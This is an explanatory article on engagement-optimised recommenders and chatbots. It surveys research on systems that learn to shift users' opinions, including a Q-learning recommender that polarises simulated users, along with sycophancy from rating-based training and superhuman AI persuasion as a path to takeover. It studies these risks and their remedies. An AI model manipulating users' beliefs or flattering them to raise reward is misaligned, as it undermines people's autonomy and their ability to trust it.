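# Manipulation of Human Thinking by Algorithms More Capable Than Today's Recommender Systems

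## How feeds and chatbots are optimised for attention

Recommender systems choose and order the items a person sees, such as posts, videos, products and search results. Platforms tune most of them for engagement, which is recorded behaviour that they count as success, including clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits. Chatbots write their answers instead of choosing from existing items, and developers tune them partly on how people rate those answers. Researchers disagree about what would happen if much more capable systems had the same targets, particularly whether such systems would change what people believe and want without their noticing. Many writers call that manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or misuses a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

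Recommenders exist because attention is scarce. *Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) describes the platform as an intermediary between a person with limited attention and "advocates" (advertisers, influencers, public agencies) who want some of it. The platform infers what the person likes from past choices and predicts how much they would like a vast number of things they have never considered. The same predictions can help a reader find a good article and an advertiser find that reader.

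### Ranking a feed

The best-documented feed belongs to X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, Twitter became the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* X has released newer versions since.

When someone opens X's For You page, the software first gathers candidate posts. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 code and counted about 1,700 candidates, some from accounts the person follows and others from strangers whose posts match the person's apparent interests.

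A neural network then uses the person's past engagement to estimate how likely they are to respond to each candidate post in various ways. The documentation X (2026) released in May lists likes, replies, reposts, clicks and follows, along with unwelcome responses such as muting the author or reporting the post. The network is a transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, and was adapted from the Grok-1 language model. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the code, counts about sixty predictions per post in the August version.

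Next the ranker multiplies each predicted probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from the weights, which the platform sets according to how much it values each response. In 2023 the weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.

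Here are three posts with invented probabilities, scored with each reply weight in turn (the other two weights stay at their 2023 values).

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 40% | 2% | 2% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| A quarrel about a local election | 6% | 3% | 4% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| A long explainer on pensions | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.24 | 0.15 |

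The quarrel's first score is 0.06 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 1 + 0.04 × 13.5 = 0.60, and nearly all of it comes from a 4% chance of a reply. With the higher reply weight the quarrel leads; with the lower one the photo does. Negative weights can matter more still. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the weight on a report at −234, so a predicted one-in-a-thousand chance that this person reports the quarrel would cut its second score from 0.26 to about 0.03 and drop it to last place. (The weight applies to the prediction for this viewer. It doesn't subtract 234 each time somebody files a report.)

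A three-post example probably overstates the reply weight's effect. When Li and Gao applied X's 2026 weights to tweets about the 2024 US election in a rebuilt version of the ranker, the order barely changed. Its rank correlation with the old order was 0.995, where 1 means the two orders are identical.

The software orders the posts by score, with some corrections. According to the blog, a second post from the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and posts from accounts the person doesn't follow keep 75%. Filters remove spam and violent material. Fifty posts remain after the ranking, and about 35 appear on the screen.

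The platform logs how a person responds to its recommendations, and engineers retrain the model on that log, so current recommendations influence later ones. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who watches several anime clips. The system infers a stronger taste for anime and recommends more of it, so it collects more evidence about anime and less about travel or science. The log is an imperfect record of what the person likes because it only covers responses to what the system showed.

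Outsiders can follow this outline but can't reproduce the feed. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's live 2025 code depended on models, services, lists or settings missing from the release. The feed also changes. In October 2026 Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

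### The user model

The prediction step uses a user model, the system's internal estimate of what a person likes and believes and how that person will respond. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) describes the classic version. A list of numbers *p* represents the person and another list *q* represents the item, with one entry for each attribute. The predicted liking is the inner product of the two lists, which is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For someone with 0.8 for comedy and 0.6 for politics, the predicted liking is 0.8 for a pure comedy and 0.6 for a purely political programme.

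The software can infer these numbers from ratings or watch time across many users. The standard methods treat *p* as fixed, which assumes that the person's tastes already exist and that showing the person things doesn't change those tastes. Much of the dispute about recommenders concerns this assumption.

### Reward now and reward later

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and reward. Dean and Morgenstern describe how it applies to a recommender. The *state* is the user together with the history so far, the *action* is the item recommended, the *reward* is the user's feedback, and the *transition* is the recommendation's effect on the state. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects a lot of reward.

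How much depends on the horizon. A myopic system chooses each item for its immediate reward r₀. A long-horizon system chooses for the total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 the long-horizon system is myopic.

Suppose a funny clip keeps someone watching for 10 minutes tonight and doesn't change their habits, so they also watch for 10 minutes on each later evening. The first episode of a serial keeps them for only 6 minutes tonight but brings them back for 12 minutes on each of the next nine evenings. A myopic system, which counts only tonight's minutes, shows the clip. A system that counts all ten evenings equally shows the serial, because it yields 6 + 9 × 12 = 114 minutes and the clip yields 10 × 10 = 100. The extra minutes come from changing the person's habits, which is the basis for the argument that such a system has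 an incentive to change its users.

*Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that many new recommenders share. For each logged history, the model proposes a small group of items, 16 in the paper's experiments. The item that matches the user's actual next choice earns a reward, and training makes the model less likely to propose the others. This is reinforcement learning, but the reward depends only on the next choice, so training a recommender this way does not imply that it plans ahead.

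### Tuning a chatbot on ratings

A chatbot starts as a language model, a network trained to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. Fluent continuation isn't the same as a helpful answer, so developers add a stage that draws on people's judgements. In the usual recipe people compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. From many such comparisons a second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r*, such that

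chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two replies get equal scores from the reward model, a judge is expected to be equally likely to prefer either one. A reply that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then shifts the chatbot towards replies that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The judges may be paid raters or users who press thumbs-up. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the judges' comparisons. Recommender engineers have borrowed these techniques, so some feeds and chatbots are now trained in similar ways.

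A rating is in one way better evidence than a click because the person has stopped to judge. But people often judge within seconds and may be unable to check the answer. If they rate agreement and flattery highly, training makes the chatbot agree and flatter more, which researchers call sycophancy. The reward normally covers a single reply or conversation, which puts most chatbot tuning near the myopic end, but the method would also let a developer reward return visits.

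### What "more capable" could mean

A more capable system could plan further ahead, model its users better, create content instead of selecting it, hold a conversation, or act across several channels. In 2026, these abilities are at very different stages of development.

Planning is the least publicly documented aspect of these systems. X's ranker scores each post independently of the other candidates, so it can't arrange a sequence at that stage, and later steps only reduce repetition. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes how OneRec, built by the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, generates the list for a whole session at once. This is still far short of a plan for someone's next six months.

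User models have changed much more. X says in its documentation that it removed every hand-built feature and now uses a transformer to infer relevance from each person's history. Language models can also write user models as text. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) reviewed 116 studies of language models in recommenders and found the models being used to generate user profiles, fill gaps in the data, choose items and explain the choices. They warn that such a profile can include an occupation or taste that the person's history doesn't support, so a more detailed profile isn't necessarily more accurate. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a more accurate profile improves advertisers' targeting as well as users' searches.

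The term "generative recommender" is misleading, because the model still selects existing items rather than creating new ones. It predicts the next item much as a language model predicts the next word. In the version that Chen and colleagues study, each catalogue item has an address of three codes, each drawn from a set of 256, and similar items share their opening codes. The model reads the addresses of a person's recent items and writes out the address of the next, one code at a time, while the software blocks any address that doesn't exist.

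Large platforms use the technology widely, mostly for the first stage of the old pipeline, which selects candidates for a separate ranker. Chen and colleagues list systems at the shopping sites Taobao, Tmall and JD and at Pinterest that pass on between 100 and 1,500 candidates. TikTok's *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), which is unrelated to the platform X, also describes a system that supplies candidates. In live tests, the system raised engagement with the category of content it served by 4.1% and overall engagement by 0.01%. Tencent's ranking model, described in *TGR* (2026), uses the generative design but still scores each item. A companion model is intended to replace the whole pipeline.

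A few systems replace the whole recommendation pipeline. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina and Ulianova, 2026) reports a live test at Yandex Music in which one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two stages of ranking. According to the survey, OneRec replaced Kuaishou's pipeline at 10.6% of its running cost. When Kuaishou showed users OneRec's own top choices, time in the app rose by 0.01%, about level with the old system. When a separate reward model picked from OneRec's 512 candidates, it rose by 0.54%. So far these papers describe cheaper and somewhat better selection, not a new kind of influence.

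Chatbots already routinely create new content, and other products are starting to do so. *A Cascaded Generative Approach for e-Commerce Recommendations* (2026) describes a shop that replaces fixed page sections with themed ones generated for each customer, such as a section grouping meats, cheeses and breads. The products still come from the catalogue. AI search tools go further when they combine passages from several web pages into one answer.

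In a chat, a person can type an objection and the system can address it in the next reply, whereas a feed has to infer the objection from the person scrolling past. Any popular chatbot does this today, but recommenders that work as conversational agents appear mostly in research.

The clearest signs that influence could be coordinated across several channels are corporate plans and shared components. Bekavac and Mayer cite Mark Zuckerberg's statement to investors that Meta was working to merge language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising. At X, the audit found that Grok, the company's chatbot, is also used in moderation, post labelling and ranking. Sharing components would make a system for coordinated influence easier to build, but it isn't evidence that anyone has built one.

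### What changes, and by how much

Changing someone's mind can mean changing at least three things: their beliefs (what they take to be true), their attitudes (how favourably they view something) or their preferences (what they would choose). Someone may come to believe that electric cars are cheap to run, still dislike them, and buy one anyway. Engagement data record only behaviour, from which the platform infers preferences. This inference can be wrong, because a person can watch an hour of something they would rather not have watched.

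To find out whether a system changed someone, researchers need to know what that person would have believed or wanted without it. No one can observe this for an individual, but a randomised experiment can estimate it for a group. Researchers randomly assign people to two versions of a feed, or to a chatbot or no chatbot, and compare the groups afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the treatment. Platforms constantly run such experiments, called A/B tests, but they mostly measure engagement, because measuring beliefs usually requires asking people.

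Studies measure answers on different scales, so researchers often convert the results into standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of answers within a group. If support for a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, averages 50 in one group and 52 in the other, with an SD of 20, the effect is 2/20, or 0.1 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the second group is at about the 54th percentile of the first. A shift of this size is hard to notice in one person, but across a country it could decide a close vote.

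Changes in the share of people who do something are most naturally measured in percentage points. A rise from 40% to 44% is four percentage points but also a 10% increase, so a headline writer can choose whichever figure sounds better. In one test by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning cut the share of users whose next item appeared among the model's top 500 from 52.8% to 47.7%, a loss of about five percentage points, or nearly 10%. A statistically significant change can also be tiny. TikTok's 0.01% gain in general engagement was statistically significant because an experiment with enough users can detect very small effects.

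### Three views

Some writers argue that systems trained for engagement will learn to change their users' tastes or habits, because the changed users can yield more reward. Others emphasise intelligence, and expect more capable systems to change people's beliefs without them noticing. Sceptics reply that people are hard to influence, and that covert influence will stay small even as the systems improve.

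## The view that engagement optimisers learn to change their users

A recommender can win more clicks by finding items that suit its users better or by changing its users to suit the items. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is probably the best-known proponent of the view that engagement training leads systems to change their users. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that social media recommenders learn "to manipulate the user through a long-term process of behavior change", and that this change makes people's choices easier to predict.

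Making users more predictable can increase clicks even if they don't want to read any more than before. Suppose an app shows one article an evening. One reader wants politics on half of all evenings and gardening on the rest, in no pattern, so the app guesses right and gets a click half the time. Another reader wants politics every evening and clicks every time. If the app could get the first reader to want politics every evening too, that reader's clicks would double.

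Russell adds that people with extreme views and tastes are more predictable, so he expects more polarisation "even though the algorithms themselves are entirely neutral". He bases this step on common sense, and it is weaker than the rest of his argument. Predictability benefits a platform only if users predictably click, and moderate people with steady hobbies may do plenty of that.

Nobody at the company has to intend any of this. In the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers specify a fixed objective and build a machine to achieve it. If the objective is more clicks, a click counts the same whether the system found a good article or changed the reader. A weak optimiser may never find ways to change the reader, but a strong one might, so on this view today's feeds show only a mild form of the problem.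 "Now imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do," Russell writes in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, at the end of a passage quoted in the 2021 blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*

Russell describes the effect in the present tense, but the evidence he cites to the Senate is theory and simulation. He cites *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which he wrote with Carroll, Dragan and colleagues. They say in it that nobody has yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

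### When changing a user pays

An example with invented numbers illustrates why a system's intelligence matters here. Suppose a system will make ten recommendations to one person. If it serves the person's present taste, it averages 0.5 clicks per recommendation, or 5.0 in total. If it instead starts with three items that build a new taste, it averages only 0.3 clicks on each of those but 0.8 on each of the remaining seven, for a total of 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.5.

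| Steps the system counts | Clicks from serving present taste | Clicks from shaping first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 14.5 |

A myopic system compares 0.5 with 0.3 and leaves the person alone. The plans tie at five steps, and shaping yields more clicks over any longer horizon. If the interaction has no fixed end and the system discounts later clicks by a factor γ per step, shaping is the better plan when γ³ is more than 0.4, or γ above about 0.74.

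Whether a system that plans ahead chooses shaping also depends on how it predicts the person will respond. Suppose the system counts all ten steps but wrongly predicts a click rate of only 0.55 after shaping. It computes 0.9 + 7 × 0.55 = 4.75, which is less than 5.0, and again leaves the person alone. It would choose shaping only if it predicted a rate of about 0.59 or more. In this case the error protects the user, and a more accurate user model would remove that protection. A more capable system is therefore more likely to choose shaping, because it plans further ahead and predicts people better.

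The example also assumes that three items can raise someone's click rate from 0.5 to 0.8. That would be an enormous effect, and most of the empirical dispute is about whether effects like this occur.

### How a system shifts its own data

Engineers often train recommenders as though recommendations didn't affect later data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where an algorithm's behaviour changes the mix of inputs it receives.

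For a news recommender this can happen in two ways. Readers may come to want different things, as Russell fears, or some of them may leave. A site that publishes inflammatory stories may put off moderates, and its recommender then looks more accurate because the people who remain are easier to predict, although nobody has changed their mind. (The argument also covers language models trained on user feedback, since changing what people like to hear is one way to get better ratings from them.)

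The paper's terms are useful for the whole dispute. An incentive is *present* when some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from one that wouldn't. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Myopic training should keep the incentive to change users hidden, because changing a user brings reward only later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game in which an agent either cooperates or defects each round. Cooperating earns half a point less than defecting in the current round but adds a full point to the next, so always cooperating averages 0 points a round and always defecting averages −0.5. The agents were trained only on the current round's points. With ordinary training, they learned to defect, as a myopic learner should.

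Then the researchers added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many copies of the learner side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large populations then often learned to cooperate. Each copy still trained on immediate reward, but earlier cooperation had raised a copy's score by the time the outer loop compared scores, so cooperating copies were more likely to survive. Even without an outer loop, one simple myopic algorithm kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. Its latest move usually matched the one before, so it credited its current cooperation with points that its earlier cooperation had earned.

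Platforms arguably have their own outer loops. Engineers who compare versions of a ranker for several weeks and keep the one that retains the most users are selecting for long-run effects, even if every version is myopic. The paper doesn't study this practice, but its results are a reason to be less reassured when a platform says it trains only on the next click.

The same paper describes a toy news site with several types of reader and article. Showing a reader an article always raises that reader's interest in its topic, and readers use the site more often when the top article interests them more. The outer loop made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made readers' interests drift sooner and further. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. In this simulation, the extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.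 Below that level, recommenders with the outer loop caused less drift than ordinary ones.

### User tampering

The learners in that toy site were simple click predictors. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) ask whether the problem also arises in recommenders that use reinforcement learning to plan. They call it "user tampering" when such a system manipulates a person's opinions through its recommendations in order to raise long-term engagement.

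Kasirzadeh and Evans use the standard decision process for reinforcement learning. In most current designs, the state is a log of recent recommendations and the person's responses to them. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their logs are identical, so the system assigns them the same state, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. To account for the difference, Kasirzadeh and Evans add a hidden variable, θ, for the interests and opinions that the log doesn't record.

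They then draw a causal influence diagram. Squares represent the system's decisions, circles represent facts about the world, diamonds represent reward, and arrows run from causes to effects. One path goes from a recommendation to the updated log and on to the reward. Designers want the system to use that path, because it amounts to recommending something the person likes and getting a click. Adding θ creates another:

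recommendation → hidden opinion → later clicks → reward

According to *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, such a diagram allows an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from a decision, through that variable, to the reward. As *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains, the system can therefore have an incentive to change a user's opinion only if content influences the opinion and the changed opinion influences the score.

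A path makes the incentive possible, but the system must also be able to move opinion in a direction that increases clicks. If shaping left the person in the ten-step example with a click rate of 0.4, the arrows would be the same, but shaping would yield only 3.7 clicks, compared with 5.0 from leaving the person alone.

Kasirzadeh and Evans make a similar distinction. They call tampering "learnable" if the system could gain reward by affecting θ. They say the system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one state, its trained policy makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations don't affect opinions.

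To see whether a system would exploit it, they simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user. Every time it chooses between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. There are five users, each with a starting chance of clicking on each source:

| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
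| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

These people change according to one rule. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, that user's chance of clicking on left-wing items is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the chance can't exceed 75%. Right-wing users change in the corresponding way when they see left-wing items, and centrists don't change. The rule simplifies a 2018 finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

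Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state and improves the estimates by trial and error. The discount factor was 0.999, so a click at the end counted almost as much as a click at the start. They then ran the trained system 10,000 times on each user.

The system settled on a three-stage routine for left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it offered mostly centrist and left-wing items, which let it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it offered mostly right-wing items, although these users seldom clicked on them. For the second half it went back to left-wing items, which the users were now more likely to click than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it offered the centrist user, whom it couldn't change, roughly what that user already liked. The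 routine also appeared with four users the system hadn't been trained on.

This strategy can produce more clicks under the paper's rules. A strong-left user who sees only left-wing items produces about 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose the system had to show 16 right-wing items before this user reached the 75% ceiling, which would take an average boost of about 4% per item. It would get 16 × 0.1 = 1.6 clicks before the ceiling and 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 afterwards, or 12.1 in all, and more if the user reached the ceiling sooner.

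Yet Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the tampering system earned little more reward than a simple baseline, which recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. This worries them because training runs kept arriving at the tampering policy even though policies with little tampering were nearly as good. A sceptic can reply that deliberate tampering had only a small advantage even in a world designed to make it possible. Both readings seem fair, though the baseline isn't entirely free of tampering either, since its random phase includes a few polarising items by chance.

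### What the simulations leave open

In both simulations, the researchers wrote the rules by which users change. Krueger and colleagues stress that the shift on their news site happens "by construction" and that their finding is about how the training method changes the speed and size of that shift. The two simulations also use conflicting rules. On the toy news site, showing people a topic always makes them more interested in it, so showing a left-wing reader mostly right-wing articles would pull that reader to the right. In the user-tampering simulation, the same articles push that reader further left. A policy that learned to exploit one set of users would often fail on the other.

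Other assumptions weaken the effect. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models people who notice that recommendations are changing them and sometimes deliberately ignore them. Under some conditions, the recommendations eventually stop having any direct effect on these people's opinions. Real people presumably resist in this way some of the time, but nobody has simulated how often they do.

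Most published systems plan over short horizons, which also weakens this view, but there are exceptions. A reply to *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* points out that Facebook has at least experimented with reinforcement learning for notifications, though the reply's writer couldn't tell whether a myopic method would have done as well.

Pinterest has gone further in at least one respect. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards, now used on several parts of the site, that credit a recommendation for deeper engagement in the session and for "use-case adoption" beyond a user's established interests, which would presumably include someone who came for recipes and starts planning a garden. In live tests the new rewards improved both engagement and retention. The paper leaves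 rewards for return visits to future work, but rewarding use-case adoption means rewarding changes in what people do, even if most of them would welcome the change.

According to the blog post, a sophisticated enough system would shape its users, but current ones probably don't, because making people more predictable is hard and any benefit would be lost among random variation and the larger gains from serving present tastes. The effect invented for the ten-step example is so large that comparing about eight shaped users with eight others would usually reveal it. If shaping added only 0.015 clicks over ten steps, a hundredth as much, the comparison would need about 90,000 people in each group. A large platform has that many users, so noise alone doesn't rule shaping out. Finding the right sequence is a harder problem, because the system has to try it on enough people before it can learn that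 it works, and logs from a myopic recommender will contain few sustained attempts at shaping anyone.

Behavioural data are also ambiguous. When someone starts clicking on a new topic, the system may have created the taste or discovered it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which people's feeds remained changed after a temporary campaign, and attributes this to discovery. The campaign gave the recommender evidence about a topic it had seldom shown, the recommender updated, and the feed stayed different because it now fitted tastes that people already had. An observer looking only at the clicks could easily have called this manipulation.

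Finally, a system may never learn a policy that it has an incentive to learn. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, but the deep-learning versions that suit large platforms have no such guarantee. The researchers call for a replication with deep Q-learning and more realistic users. Sparr (2022) built on their work in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* by giving recommenders rewards designed to encourage manipulation. Sparr doesn't try to prove that such tampering happens now, or even that current user models make it possible.

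The argument is therefore much stronger about incentives than about present-day feeds. A long-horizon reward creates an incentive to change people's opinions if it depends on those opinions and recommendations can move them. How much any deployed system acts on that incentive is a separate empirical question.

### Taking the incentive away

If the trouble comes from an incentive, designers might remove that incentive instead of trying to list every kind of manipulation. Myopic training is the obvious way, but an outer loop can bring the incentive back. Krueger and colleagues proposed "context swapping", which moves each learner between separate copies of the environment so that it doesn't benefit from the changes it makes to its users. This largely worked in their small games but failed on the toy news site.

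*Agent Incentives* suggests that designers build a model of what the person likes now. They would reward the system for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks the person actually makes, so the system would gain no reward by changing the person's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the model would become outdated, so someone who developed an interest in politics independently of the system would keep getting a feed based on their old interests. *Discovering Agents* (2022) adds that, depending on how the designers obtained the user model, the system may still adapt its behaviour to the way its recommendations influence people.

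Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general version. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs are a likely example, since few people would trust an engineer to specify the correct ones. The training objective then leaves out any reward that arrives by way of the delicate part:

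- ordinary objective: the reward from an action, given the opinions that result from that action
- path-specific objective: the reward from the same action, given the opinions that would have resulted from some default action

In their example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent scores every plan as though the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. The agent can therefore respond to a change in the delicate part of the world, here the person's position, without having a reason to cause one.

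In the ten-step example, a path-specific system would score the shaping plan as if the person's taste had stayed the same. The three shaping items would still earn 0.9 in total, and the seven later ones at most 0.5 each, so the plan would score no more than 4.4. Serving the present taste would score 5.0, so the system would choose that instead, however far ahead it planned.

It is hard to find out what the person's opinions would have been under the default. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments can't identify the quantity the method needs without further assumptions. Designers can simulate the person under a trusted default policy, assume a typical rate of change, or freeze opinions at their starting point. Simulation is the most principled choice, but it requires a good model of how recommendations change people, which a manipulative system would also need.

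Designers must also choose the right things to protect. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* warns that removing the incentive to influence one variable achieves little if another acts as a proxy for it. For example, a platform might protect political opinions but still reward loyalty. If the easiest way to make people loyal is to make them partisan, the system would have much the same effect on their opinions as before.

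### Drift without an incentive

The strongest objection to all these remedies is that a system can change people without gaining anything from the change. Farquhar and colleagues reran the toy news site simulation, marking readers' interests as delicate. Their method slowed the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because people in that simulation always grow more interested in what they see. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it in the end, because it made the recommenders more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often.

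Dean and Morgenstern reach a similar result with a different rule, in which people's tastes move towards things they like and away from things they dislike. The person in the earlier example starts with 0.8 for comedy and 0.6 for politics. A myopic system shows them a pure comedy, because that has the highest predicted liking. Each viewing strengthens their taste for comedy, so the system shows comedy again. With a step size of 0.1 for each viewing, the paper's formula gives 0.96 for comedy and 0.28 for politics after ten viewings. The person has lost more than half of their interest in politics, even though the system chose each item only for its immediate predicted liking. This rule is also hand-written, but Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern with another hand-written rule. Their myopic recommender pushed simulated users towards the same spot as a long-horizon recommender did,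 but less strongly.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They think political preferences might qualify, because many influences already pull people in different directions. But they also describe a case where this assumption would fail. The content a person finds most interesting might also be the content that radicalises them, and a recommender would then serve it even with no incentive to radicalise anyone.

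Designers could go further and require the system to keep people as they are. Dean and Morgenstern describe an algorithm that keeps tastes roughly constant, provided the catalogue is varied enough. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and Krueger and colleagues often prefer a system with no incentive to influence people's preferences over one with an incentive to preserve them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining a good objective for a system whose users can change. Each either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

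## The view that more intelligent systems will move beliefs unnoticed

Some writers think that capability itself is the danger. They argue that a system good enough at influencing people could change beliefs on a large scale whether its developers trained it to win clicks, sell shoes or answer questions. An engagement target may make this more likely, but they think the danger would remain even if developers removed the incentive to change users.

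Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave an early version of this view when he said he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence (Lee, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, 2023). Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he described a scenario he finds scarier than misuse or a deliberate AI takeover, in which the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations and ends up subtly convincing people of something without any intention behind it. Burtell and Woodside (2023) had also warned in *Artificial Influence* that AI systems may persuade people even when nobody designed them to.

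The main recent statement of this view is Linch's (2026) *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay for the research group Forethought. Linch thinks AI could soon persuade people much better than the best humans do, and that this skill is central to many of the most likely ways an AI could take power. Even without a takeover, such persuasion could leave people with false beliefs or entrench preferences they would have dropped after better reflection.

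Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include lies and emotional pressure but also true facts chosen to mislead, control over what people pay attention to, and changes in what people think others believe (for instance, convincing each general that the other generals support a coup). The definition also covers sycophancy, a behavior that training produces and that may involve no plan. This breadth makes it easier to argue that AI will become superhuman at persuasion, since there are more ways to qualify.

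### Room above the best human persuaders

The argument starts from differences in people's skill. Linch describes an average person, an average professional doing their own job, and, at the peak, people like Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. A superhuman persuader would be meaningfully better than those at the peak in several important respects. It wouldn't need "cognitive exploits", meaning inputs that hijack a person's thinking the way malicious code hijacks a program.

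It is harder to tell how far persuasive skill can exceed the average, because luck also affects persuaders' results. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled canvassers each talk to 100 people, and each conversation has a 10% chance of success. Most canvassers will win over between 4 and 16 people, and the luckiest will probably win over about 20. Someone comparing the results might think that canvasser had twice the average skill. Luck is even harder to separate from skill in political careers, which involve far fewer attempts.

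Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, estimates that present systems are somewhere between the average person and the average professional at persuasion overall. Linch gives more weight to the modest effects seen in the real world than to experiments such as those in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), where AI beat champion debaters. The argument therefore depends on AI improving further, and on it being possible to persuade better than the best humans do.

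One reason to expect that people won't notice a more intelligent system moving their beliefs is that persuasion is partly a search problem. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, points out that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. Suppose a saver has a poor pension and ten others would each be an improvement. An assistant can recommend whichever of the ten pays its operator most, and everything it tells the saver can be true. A more intelligent system could find overlaps between the operator's interests and the user's that people miss. Binder therefore treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on what AI could do, and expects even that bound to be well above human level for sufficiently intelligent models.

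This seems right, but only where the two sides' interests overlap. It doesn't show that a system could talk people into things that are bad for them.

### What software can do that people can't

A canvasser who holds 30 conversations a day for 220 days reaches 6,600 people a year. A chatbot's operator can run as many copies as the computers allow, and no copy gets tired or loses patience. The blog post *Risks from AI persuasion* identifies personal time as the main limit on existing persuasion. Friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than campaigns do, but campaigns can't hire them in large numbers. If people spend a lot of time with AI, it could change opinion a lot without being more persuasive than a human.

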